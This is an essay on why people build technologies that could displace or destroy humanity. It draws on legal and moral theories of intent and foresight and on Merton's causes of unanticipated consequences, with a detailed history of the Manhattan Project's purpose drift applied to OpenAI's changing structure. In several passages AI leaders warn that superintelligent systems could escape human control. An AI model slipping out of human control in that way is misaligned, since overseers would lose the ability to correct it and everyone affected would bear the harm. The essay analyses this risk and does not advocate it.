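# Why people build technologies that could displace or destroy humanity

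## What the question asks

People have repeatedly built technologies whose worst effects they did not want. Oil companies sold petrol with a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking, and the lead poisoned people. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe gases for refrigerators, and the gases thinned the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped the United States build one first, and nuclear weapons have existed ever since. In some such cases nobody foresaw the harm, but in others people knew a good deal about it and went on. The question of why they went on has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because several of the people who lead its development say openly that it could escape human control.

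### A current example

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", for reasons ranging from scientific discovery to national security. They also warned that even if a system does what its developers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

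These two claims are compatible, just as a person can want both faster cars and a speed limit. OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him and that the details would matter a lot.

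The puzzle is that OpenAI means to keep building towards a point that it considers dangerous and cannot yet locate. It is doing so before anyone has set a cap on how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence, a decision it left to society. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also complained that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

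OpenAI is not alone in this. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh's September 2026 article for Fortune, described executives who fear a race they are also trying to win. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had just argued that companies must slow their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up, but the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry acting together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, instead left and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

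A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and also the work of achieving that match. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It worries people like Coxon because it could leave humans less time to notice and correct a fault.

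Researchers dispute whether AI could destroy humanity, and some think the danger is small. If it is, building AI needs no more special explanation than building aeroplanes. Even then, it makes sense to ask why people who believe in the danger work on AI, because people act on what they believe.

### Destroying and displacing

Destroying humanity means killing everyone, or so many people that the species does not recover. Displacing humanity means taking away people's economic role, their power to decide or their place as the dominant species, whether or not anyone dies. A technology can do either without the other. A large enough nuclear war could kill most people without leaving a successor in charge. AI systems could come to make the important decisions in companies and then in governments, while the human population stayed well fed and kept growing.

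The OpenAI statement is about displacement. Altman and Brockman wrote of individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future, and did not mention extinction. Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives suggests something worse. The two fears are often linked, since people who had lost control of a superintelligence could no longer stop it from harming them, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Displacement could happen through many small, voluntary, convenient steps. It is also less obviously bad, and a person could welcome it, or think it a fair trade, without wishing anybody dead.

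### Intending, foreseeing and being able to foresee

Criminal lawyers distinguish between the results a person wanted, the results he foresaw and the results he should have foreseen, while everyday talk about blame lumps them together. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, has four grades of culpability. A driver who steers at a pedestrian in order to hit him acts purposely. If he drives through a crowd to reach a hospital, wishing nobody harm but aware that he is practically certain to injure someone, he acts knowingly. If he races past a school at closing time and consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, he acts recklessly. If he never thinks about his worn brakes, he acts negligently, because a reasonable person would have been aware of the risk. A driver whose brakes fail because of a hidden flaw in the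 metal fits none of the four grades.

Altman and Brockman do not want people to lose control, and they describe the loss as something that may happen, well short of a practical certainty. That rules out the two upper grades. What remains is a risk that they see and choose to run, and whether one calls this reckless turns on the word "unjustifiable". A developer who replies that the benefits are worth the risk, or that competitors would run it anyway, is contesting that word. (The comparison is with the states of mind in the Code. It implies nothing about criminal liability.)

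Moral philosophers have an older tool for the same purpose, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The usual illustration compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will with one who attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second, even if both kill the same number of people.

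Under the doctrine, not intending a harm is never enough to justify causing it. The good must also be weighty enough to compensate for the harm, and plausible versions require the agent to look for less harmful ways of achieving it. A doctor may give a dying patient a dose of painkiller that she believes will hasten death, but she may not give a lethal dose for kidney stones, even if she aims only to relieve the pain. The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further and argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. By that standard, whether a developer is acting in good faith depends on what it has given up to make the harm smaller.

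Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, indicate that people are more inclined to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. This can mislead anyone who applies these categories to history, because a claim that people meant to cause a harm may reflect the speaker's anger at the outcome as much as what those people had in mind. Letters and minutes written before the harm appeared are better evidence of intent than anything written after.

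Foreseeability is harder to define than intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough. They disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a teacher who fails to prepare for a class and then gives a student a wrong answer. On a strict view, she is responsible only for consequences she foresaw, so she isn't to blame for misleading the student if it never occurred to her that she might mislead anyone. On a wider view, she is also responsible for consequences she could reasonably have foreseen.

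The wider view fits ordinary judgement better, but the philosopher Daniel Miller objects that a person can fail to foresee something foreseeable through no fault of her own. If blameless ignorance excuses what people do, it should also excuse the consequences, so foreseeability alone cannot be enough for blame. One reply is to define "foreseeable" more strictly. Several philosophers have argued, about other kinds of unwitting wrongdoing, that an agent is to blame for not noticing something only if she had the capacity to notice it, had a fair opportunity to use that capacity, and should have used it. For an inventor, we can ask whether methods existed to detect the harm, whether she had the time and access to apply them, and whether it was her job to look.

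Most of these philosophers think it is enough to foresee the type of harm. The teacher need not have predicted the student's question, only the risk of misleading the class. Likewise, a manufacturer who knows that a substance is poisonous need not predict which children will breathe it. But a type can be too broad to be meaningful, since anybody can foresee that an invention might "cause something bad". The OpenAI warning is more specific than that, because it names loss of human control as the harm, but it doesn't describe how that harm would come about.

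### Merton's five causes

In his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons why people's actions so often have results they did not expect. The paper is about conduct in which people have motives and choose between alternatives.

Ignorance comes first, because nobody can anticipate everything. A gardener plants a shrub and discovers three years later that its roots have cracked a drain. People make errors when they have the relevant facts but misjudge them, often by repeating a habit that worked before. For example, a driver who has always braked hard on dry roads does the same on ice and skids.

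Merton's third cause is a pressing immediate interest, which keeps people from considering later effects. A student drinks coffee until two in the morning to revise for an exam, then sits it half asleep. He could easily have foreseen this if he had been less anxious about revising. Basic values can have a similar effect, because they require or forbid certain acts whatever the long-term result. For example, a family that feels obliged never to refuse a relative lends money it cannot spare and is soon unable to help anyone.

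The last kind is the self-defeating prediction, which turns out false because people act on it. A radio station warns of heavy traffic on the motorway, drivers take other roads, and the motorway stays clear. Warnings about dangerous technology are hard to judge afterwards for the same reason. If people heed a warning and the disaster does not come, the person who gave it looks like an alarmist, because the outcome is the same as if there had never been any danger.

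The list is ninety years old and holds up well, but it does not cover everything at issue here. Merton was explaining results that people did not expect, whereas in the OpenAI statement people described a bad result in advance. He also focused mainly on what the actor knows and wants at the moment of acting, but a technology passes to other people, and a large project can run for years while the people in charge and their reasons both change.

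### Four gaps between intent and consequence

A defensible purpose can end in serious harm in four ways. These draw on Merton's causes and the distinctions about foresight, and also account for other people and the passage of time.

Sometimes nobody could have known about the harm. This is the innocent form of what Merton called ignorance. The test is what people could have found out at the time with the instruments and theories they had. Inventors and companies have an incentive to claim this explanation because it is the most forgiving. Frontier AI developers cannot claim it for loss of control in general, because they have named that danger themselves, but they might still claim it for a particular failure that no one had thought of.

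A second gap occurs when people know about a harm but discount it. They may judge it unlikely, distant, or smaller than the benefit, or it may be an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Immediate interest and basic values can both lead people to discount a harm, and so can competition, when each company expects to lose by being careful alone. Deliberate ignorance also belongs here. A firm that declines to test a product it suspects is harmful is already treating the possible harm as less important than the sale, even though it does not strictly know that the harm exists.

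A third kind of harm comes from other users. A locksmith publishes a video to help people who have lost their keys, and a burglar watches it. The locksmith still means to help, and his knowledge may be perfect, but the burglar uses the video with a different intention. Specialists call technologies, materials and findings "dual-use" when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and it is hard to say how much blame their makers deserve for the harm. The locksmith can easily foresee that some burglar will watch the video, but he cannot know which one, and withholding it would deny help to everybody who is locked out.

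Finally, harm can come from purpose drift, in which a project continues after the original reason for it has weakened, and acquires new reasons. People can then use it in a harmful way that no one had in mind when they approved it. For example, a school installs cameras after a spate of thefts. The thefts stop, but the cameras stay, and a later head teacher uses them to check when staff arrive. Purpose drift is the easiest of the four to miss from the inside, because no one has to decide to do something worse. The people who began the work weighed its dangers against the original reason, so someone has to weigh them again when that reason goes.

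## How the atomic bomb outlived the reason for building it

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and it surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first American test. The work continued, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in Japan, which lacked the resources to make such a weapon. The project is the obvious historical case of purpose drift, but this reading is disputed because some of the men in charge may have had Japan in mind long before they stopped fearing Germany.

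### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and moved to London. That September he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had called the idea of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale moonshine. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he was thinking about this on a walk through the city when he stopped at a red light, and that as he crossed the road he saw how it might be done. If some element split when hit by a neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nucleus) and released two neutrons, the process could sustain itself.

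One neutron would produce two, two would produce four, and so on. Eighty doublings would split about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction dies out in a lump smaller than the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split a nucleus. Szilard set out these ideas in a patent application in the spring of 1934 without knowing which element would work. His first candidate had been beryllium, because of an error in the published mass of helium.

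Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had grand peaceful uses in mind. In 1932 he had told an acquaintance in Berlin that only atomic energy could give people the means to leave the solar system. But he had also read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had foreseen the weapon years before anyone found an element to make it from, so the bomb can't be explained by ignorance of what it would do.

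At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to hold back their papers on it. In the summer of 1939 he brought his views to Albert Einstein, as Einstein later reminded President Roosevelt in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45* (1945). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard wrote the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed that August. The letter warned that an extremely powerful bomb had become conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

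The letter said that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in a memorandum for the British government that a few pounds of uranium-235, the rare lighter form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. They argued that no shelter would protect people from it and that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of another. They also warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

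Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, had arrived at the same idea of deterrence on his own. He told the historian Sherwin (1989), in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that he had shown his calculations to his old professor in Poland in August 1939. The professor found no mistake in them but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Then Germany overran Poland, and Rotblat put his scruples aside. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on people's motives for joining the bomb project records that he wanted the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and never envisaged dropping it, even on Germans. The American physicist Richard Feynman interrupted his doctoral research for a similar reason. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, Feynman (1981) said he had felt he should help protect civilisation, because he knew of nothing that would stop the Germans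 from building a bomb if the Americans could.

If the only reason to build an atomic bomb is to deter an enemy from using one, that reason lasts only as long as the enemy might have one. Anyone who held this view in 1940 was in effect also saying that the work should stop once that possibility was ruled out.

Officials in Washington held a broader view. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy got the bomb first, and that using atomic bombs might decide the war (quoted in Makhijani, 1995, *“Always” the target?*). Roosevelt replied two days later that he wanted the whole project pushed, with due regard to time (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

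### A race with one runner

The Americans raced to build the bomb before Germany, whose own project was making little progress. They had reasons to overestimate the Germans. Many of the project's leading scientists had studied with the German physicists they now feared, and their terror spread to everyone else, as Leona Marshall Libby, who worked on the reactors, recalled in a passage quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, thought that in a long war Germany might have a usable bomb first, and that the United States might then suffer the first attacks before it could retaliate. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, later defended the decision to build the bomb. He did not blame the young people who called it a mistake, since they had not lived through the terrifying time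 when Hitler seemed to be winning the race.

Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission code-named Alsos, which had followed the Allied armies into Europe, reached Strasbourg and found that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project, as The New York Review of Books describes. Rotblat may have known earlier. He told Sherwin that James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists in America, had passed on intelligence to this effect in October. This surprised Sherwin, who had written a book on the subject and knew of no firm information before Alsos. In The New York Review of Books version, Chadwick passed the Alsos findings on to Rotblat. Both versions rest on Rotblat's memory decades later, and they differ by a couple of months at most.

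He had worked out much of it for himself anyway. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, he saw how much money, labour and machinery the Americans needed, and how far they still had to go. If the job took the United States this long, he reasoned, Germany would not finish it while fighting a war on two fronts. Anyone at Los Alamos who thought about it could have reached the same conclusion without access to intelligence reports.

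Most of his colleagues were still afraid. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that most members of the project learned what Alsos had found only after the war. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in constant apprehension of German achievements until the last day of the European war. The project's leaders could have known by the end of 1944 that the original reason for the bomb no longer held, but a typical scientist found out only when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. For him, the question of why he carried on covers only the three months between the surrender and Hiroshima.

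### One who left and those who stayed

Rotblat had doubts about the purpose of the work before he had any about Germany. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. In 1989 he gave Sherwin a weaker version, in which this was one purpose among others. The difference matters if the remark is used as evidence of the project's purpose. Rotblat admitted that he could vouch only for the meaning of Groves's remark, not for the exact words.

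Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project once he was sure that Germany had no bomb. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His colleagues did not know he had resigned on principle, so his decision had no influence on them.

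The reason Rotblat heard most often from scientists who stayed on the project was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the theory was right, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and put off their objections until peace came. A few agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers. In his view, all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, while most were content to let others decide how to use their work. His sample was odd because he could not discuss the matter with anyone once he had given notice, so he had to rely on conversations from before then and from long afterward. He was also judging colleagues who had made the opposite choice. Still, the minority's three motives are not discreditable, and scientists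 with the first two meant to face the moral question later.

Feynman gave a different and less flattering explanation for his own conduct. He said he had joined the project because of the danger that Germany would build a bomb first, and had then worked so hard that he forgot why he had begun. When Germany fell, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think," he told the BBC, and he called this immoral. After Hiroshima he drank and played the drums on the bonnet of a jeep. Some time later, in a New York restaurant, he worked out how much of the city one such bomb would destroy, and for a while afterward, whenever he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were foolish.

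If Feynman's memory is right, he kept working on the bomb without replacing his original reason for building it. Merton's idea of a pressing immediate interest fits him well, since his interest was the next technical problem. His case also suggests that a project's founding purpose can lapse without anyone being dishonest, as long as everyone is busy. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) contrasts Los Alamos, where people were racing to assemble the weapon, with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had by then solved its main problems and was where the organised objections arose.

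### Money, priority and Congress

By this time the project had grown enormous. Roosevelt endorsed a high priority for it in June 1942, and in September Groves obtained the right to use the top rating, AAA, whenever a slightly lower one was not enough. These ratings determined whose orders American factories filled first. According to an Army history that Makhijani quotes, the bomb project in some periods used more AAA ratings than all other programmes combined.

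Congress was paying for a project it was not allowed to know about. On 25 February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and that members of Congress had heard rumours of great waste. The War Department had already turned away a Senate committee, led by Harry Truman, that wanted to see the site in Washington State. Now Congressman Engel of the appropriations subcommittee was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson had told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project.

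Other officials saw the risk of an investigation if the project failed. Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that if it succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the mobilisation of the American economy, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Makhijani takes these remarks as evidence that the officials needed the bomb to have a decisive effect on the war.

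The documents prove less than that. Madigan and Byrnes were worried about a bomb that did not work, and a working bomb left in storage would not have been the same kind of failure. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and perhaps arranging a tour for four trusted legislators. He did not suggest hurrying or dropping the bomb to keep Congress quiet.

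Byers quotes a note Groves made on 27 March 1945 about a talk with the under secretary, who had asked whether anybody was flinching from the use of the bomb. Groves said he had heard of no one. He added that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of all those who had authorised the work or even permitted it. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove the element of a race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Six weeks before Germany surrendered, two senior officials thus acknowledged that the original reason for the bomb was about to disappear and agreed that the work should continue anyway. Groves mentioned reputation as one consideration, although nothing shows that it was the main one.

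Within a month, Groves (1945) put the new reason in writing in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. He wrote that the weapon's purpose was to win the present war more quickly and save American lives and treasure, and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. According to Szilard's recollection, as Byers reports it, Byrnes raised a third use for the bomb when Szilard visited him that spring to argue for international control. Byrnes told him that possessing the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

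### What became of the objections

The Chicago scientists tried to reopen the question after Germany's surrender. James Franck, a refugee from Germany, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Seaborg, and on 11 June 1945 it completed what is now called the Franck Report. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

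Franck and colleagues based their argument mainly on the consequences for the post-war world. Other countries knew the basic physics and could find uranium, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on atomic weapons. If no agreement was possible, the case for delaying the first explosion was even stronger, because that explosion would start an arms race, and a later start would leave the Americans further ahead. They expected other nations to take three or four years to overcome the head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

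They also answered the claim that Congress and the public would want a return on so much taxpayers' money. They pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas, yet polls showed that Americans would disapprove of using it even to speed up victory over Japan. The public could evidently understand that a government might prepare a weapon and keep it for an extreme emergency. Their reply was sensible, and it shows that people in the project noticed the pressure of sunk costs at the time.

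Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save. But Byers points out that the committee had weighed those lives against the loss of confidence abroad. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the document.

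The government had in any case nearly decided to use the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, had recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's four scientific advisers (Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) answered Franck on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they wanted the government to tell its allies first, including Russia. According to the short history *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee sided with the advisers on 21 June and named a war plant surrounded by other buildings as the kind of target it had in mind.

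Szilard then wrote to the president directly. His first version, dated 3 July, asked for a flat ban on using the bomb against Japan. He collected 59 signatures for it (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), then softened the text to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), carried 70 names, including his own. The signers said the original reason for building the bomb no longer held, because they had feared an atomic attack on the United States and that danger had passed with Germany's defeat. They asked Truman, who had become president on Roosevelt's death in April, not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them.

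Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, before the military stopped the petition there. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. Groves had insisted on official channels, so Compton sent the petition to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who held it until August. By then Stimson and Truman were in Europe, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither man saw it before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Meanwhile, Groves was looking for something to use against Szilard, who had written the petition. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter asking Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard.

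Most of the workforce could not have signed, because Groves told people only what they needed for their own tasks, and many did not know they were making a bomb. The number of objectors is therefore weak evidence of how many there would have been if the workers had known what the project was for.

### Was Japan always the target?

On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". If he was right, the planners had the same purpose throughout, while the scientists believed it was something else. That would weaken the idea that the project's purpose drifted, at least among its leaders.

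Makhijani found some support for Groves in the minutes of the Military Policy Committee for 5 May 1943. The committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and the general view was that it should be dropped on Japanese ships gathered in the Pacific harbour of Truk. One general suggested Tokyo, but the others preferred deep water, where a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage. They chose the Japanese because the Germans would be more likely to learn something from the bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him this in 1995. Seaborg, too, had believed until the German surrender that Germany would be the target.

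In the second half of 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. Two official historians, Hewlett and Anderson, inferred that Japan was already the target, because the Army Air Forces never meant to use the B-29 in Europe. But their commander also insisted on an American aircraft, which would have ruled out the British Lancaster whatever the target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might, "after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese, and the summary of their meeting did not mention using it on Germany. Byers adds that several historians who searched the documents found no systematic discussion of using it in Europe.

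Makhijani himself calls the evidence fragmentary and describes the talk about Truk as a blue-sky exercise. In May 1943 the invasion of France was a year away and nobody had a bomb. The minutes also show that the committee took the German programme seriously, since its argument for Truk was that German scientists might learn from a bomb that failed to explode on Germany. The members could fear a German bomb and still consider Japan the better target for an American one.

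The case that leaders concealed the bomb's target from the scientists is weak for 1943 and much stronger from the autumn of 1944. In 1943 a committee had expressed only a passing view, so there was no decision to hide. After Roosevelt and Churchill met, however, they had a target in mind, while the scientists still believed it was Germany. Groves did not need to lie to them, because his rule that each person should know only his own task was enough to conceal the target. Fear of Germany kept them working.

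Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 had they known that Germany would not be the target, and concedes that the question can't be answered from the record. May 1945 offers a partial test, because everyone knew by then. Some people wrote reports and signed petitions, but there was no wave of resignations. By that time, though, they had given the project years of their lives and were weeks away from seeing whether the bomb worked, so refugees deciding in 1943 might have behaved differently.

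### The argument that the bomb ended a war

Many people think none of this needs a special explanation. The United States was at war with Japan. American commanders were preparing an invasion for 1 November 1945 and expected enormous losses, and a new weapon might make the invasion unnecessary. The Scientific Panel (1945), a group of four advisers to the Interim Committee, wrote of an obligation to the nation to use the weapons to help save American lives. Libby, the physicist who remembered the terror of a German bomb, had no regrets afterwards and said that people in a war to the death do not stand around asking whether it is right.

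In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or an invasion. Nobody had that finding in July 1945, although some American commanders were already saying that blockade and conventional bombing could force a surrender. The Soviet Union declared war two days after Hiroshima, which makes the bombs' effect even harder to isolate. Byers leans towards the view that the Americans were mainly playing power politics, but acknowledges that historians still disagree about whether the bombs were necessary.

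Ending the war was a genuine reason for building the bomb, and an early one. Bush had put it to Roosevelt in 1942, well before there were budgets or reputations to protect. Officials began the project with two reasons, and this one still applied when the other no longer did. Drift describes the scientists better than the officials, because many scientists had joined to stop Hitler from using a bomb and ended up making one for use against a country that had none.

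The end of the German threat still changed what the bomb had to be weighed against. The United States had accepted the dangers of creating atomic weapons when the alternative seemed to be a world in which only Hitler had them. By the spring of 1945, the alternative was a longer war with Japan, still a serious harm. The Interim Committee considered how to use the bomb, but Franck and his colleagues had asked the highest political leaders to make a broader comparison that included the coming arms race, and their paper may not have got past an assistant.

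### A sequence in five steps

With these reservations, the case yields a pattern to look for in other projects:

1. People begin dangerous work for a reason that depends on some fact about the world, such as an enemy's having the same weapon.
2. They commit money, staff and reputations to it, until stopping would look like failure.
3. The fact turns out to be false or ceases to be true, and the original reason goes with it.
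4. Another reason takes its place, often one that some of those in charge held already.
5. People who object either leave or never learn enough to object effectively.

The steps can come in a different order. The Manhattan Project was secret almost from the start, and the idea of using the bomb to win the war came more than two years before the German threat collapsed. The pattern also doesn't prove that continuing was wrong, since the later reason may be as good as the first. But it does mean that a project can reach its final use without anyone having approved that use on its own merits. A real review when the first reason failed, with the power to stop the work, would be evidence against drift in a given case. So would an original purpose that already covered the final use.

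American military estimates from soon after the war put the death toll at about 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. Later Japanese estimates, which include people who died of burns and radiation up to the end of 1945, are about 140,000 and 70,000. After the war with Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Recent counts put the total at roughly 12,000 in nine countries. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of them.

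## How the purposes of AI companies have changed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that planned to work without needing to make money. Just under eleven years later, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded out of concern for safety, raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. The five-step sequence drawn from the Manhattan Project offers a way to examine the years between. In that sequence, people start with a reason that depends on a fact, their commitments grow, the fact no longer holds, they adopt a new reason, and those who might object leave or know too little.

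A company can change its purposes for good reasons rather than by drifting. Someone who has changed her mind for a good reason can usually say what she used to think, what new fact changed her mind, and why that fact matters. It is also a good sign if the new view works against her interests, since people seldom talk themselves into conclusions that hurt them.

### A laboratory with no shareholders

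OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a research company that wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. Its founders expected AI to eventually match human performance on virtually every intellectual task. They found it hard to imagine how much good that could do, or how much damage if AI were built or used wrongly. Nobody could predict when it would happen, so they wanted a leading laboratory to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

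This reason depended on the fact that a laboratory had to be among the leaders to have any influence on the outcome, and on the fact that donations were enough to keep it there. OpenAI therefore fits the start of the sequence well.

The founders also said they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". This wording appears in the copy Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

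In 2018 OpenAI published a charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it feared a race late in the development of AGI that would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

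In this clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to give up its lead in certain circumstances. Like Rotblat's belief that the bomb was only for deterring Germany, the promise made future work depend on a fact specified in advance. But OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

### The cost of computing

OpenAI believed for about three years that donations would be enough. By March 2019 it had seen that the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and it expected to need billions of dollars. No existing legal form suited it, so it created what it called a capped-profit company, controlled by the non-profit's board (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the charter came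 first, even if they lost their whole stake. The new company had about 100 employees and was not working on commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

This looks like a reasoned change. One of the two assumptions behind the original plan had turned out to be false, and OpenAI admitted it and explained what it was doing instead. OpenAI also explained the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying it limited returns so that it would have no incentive to capture value without bound and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

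OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Such a company must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Fortune (2025) reported that observers saw the change as critical if OpenAI was to keep raising the billions it needed for models and data centres. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in the company's value, which the company described as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". The earlier post had treated an unlimited claim on growth as a danger. OpenAI had good commercial reasons for the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's stated purpose for the cap.

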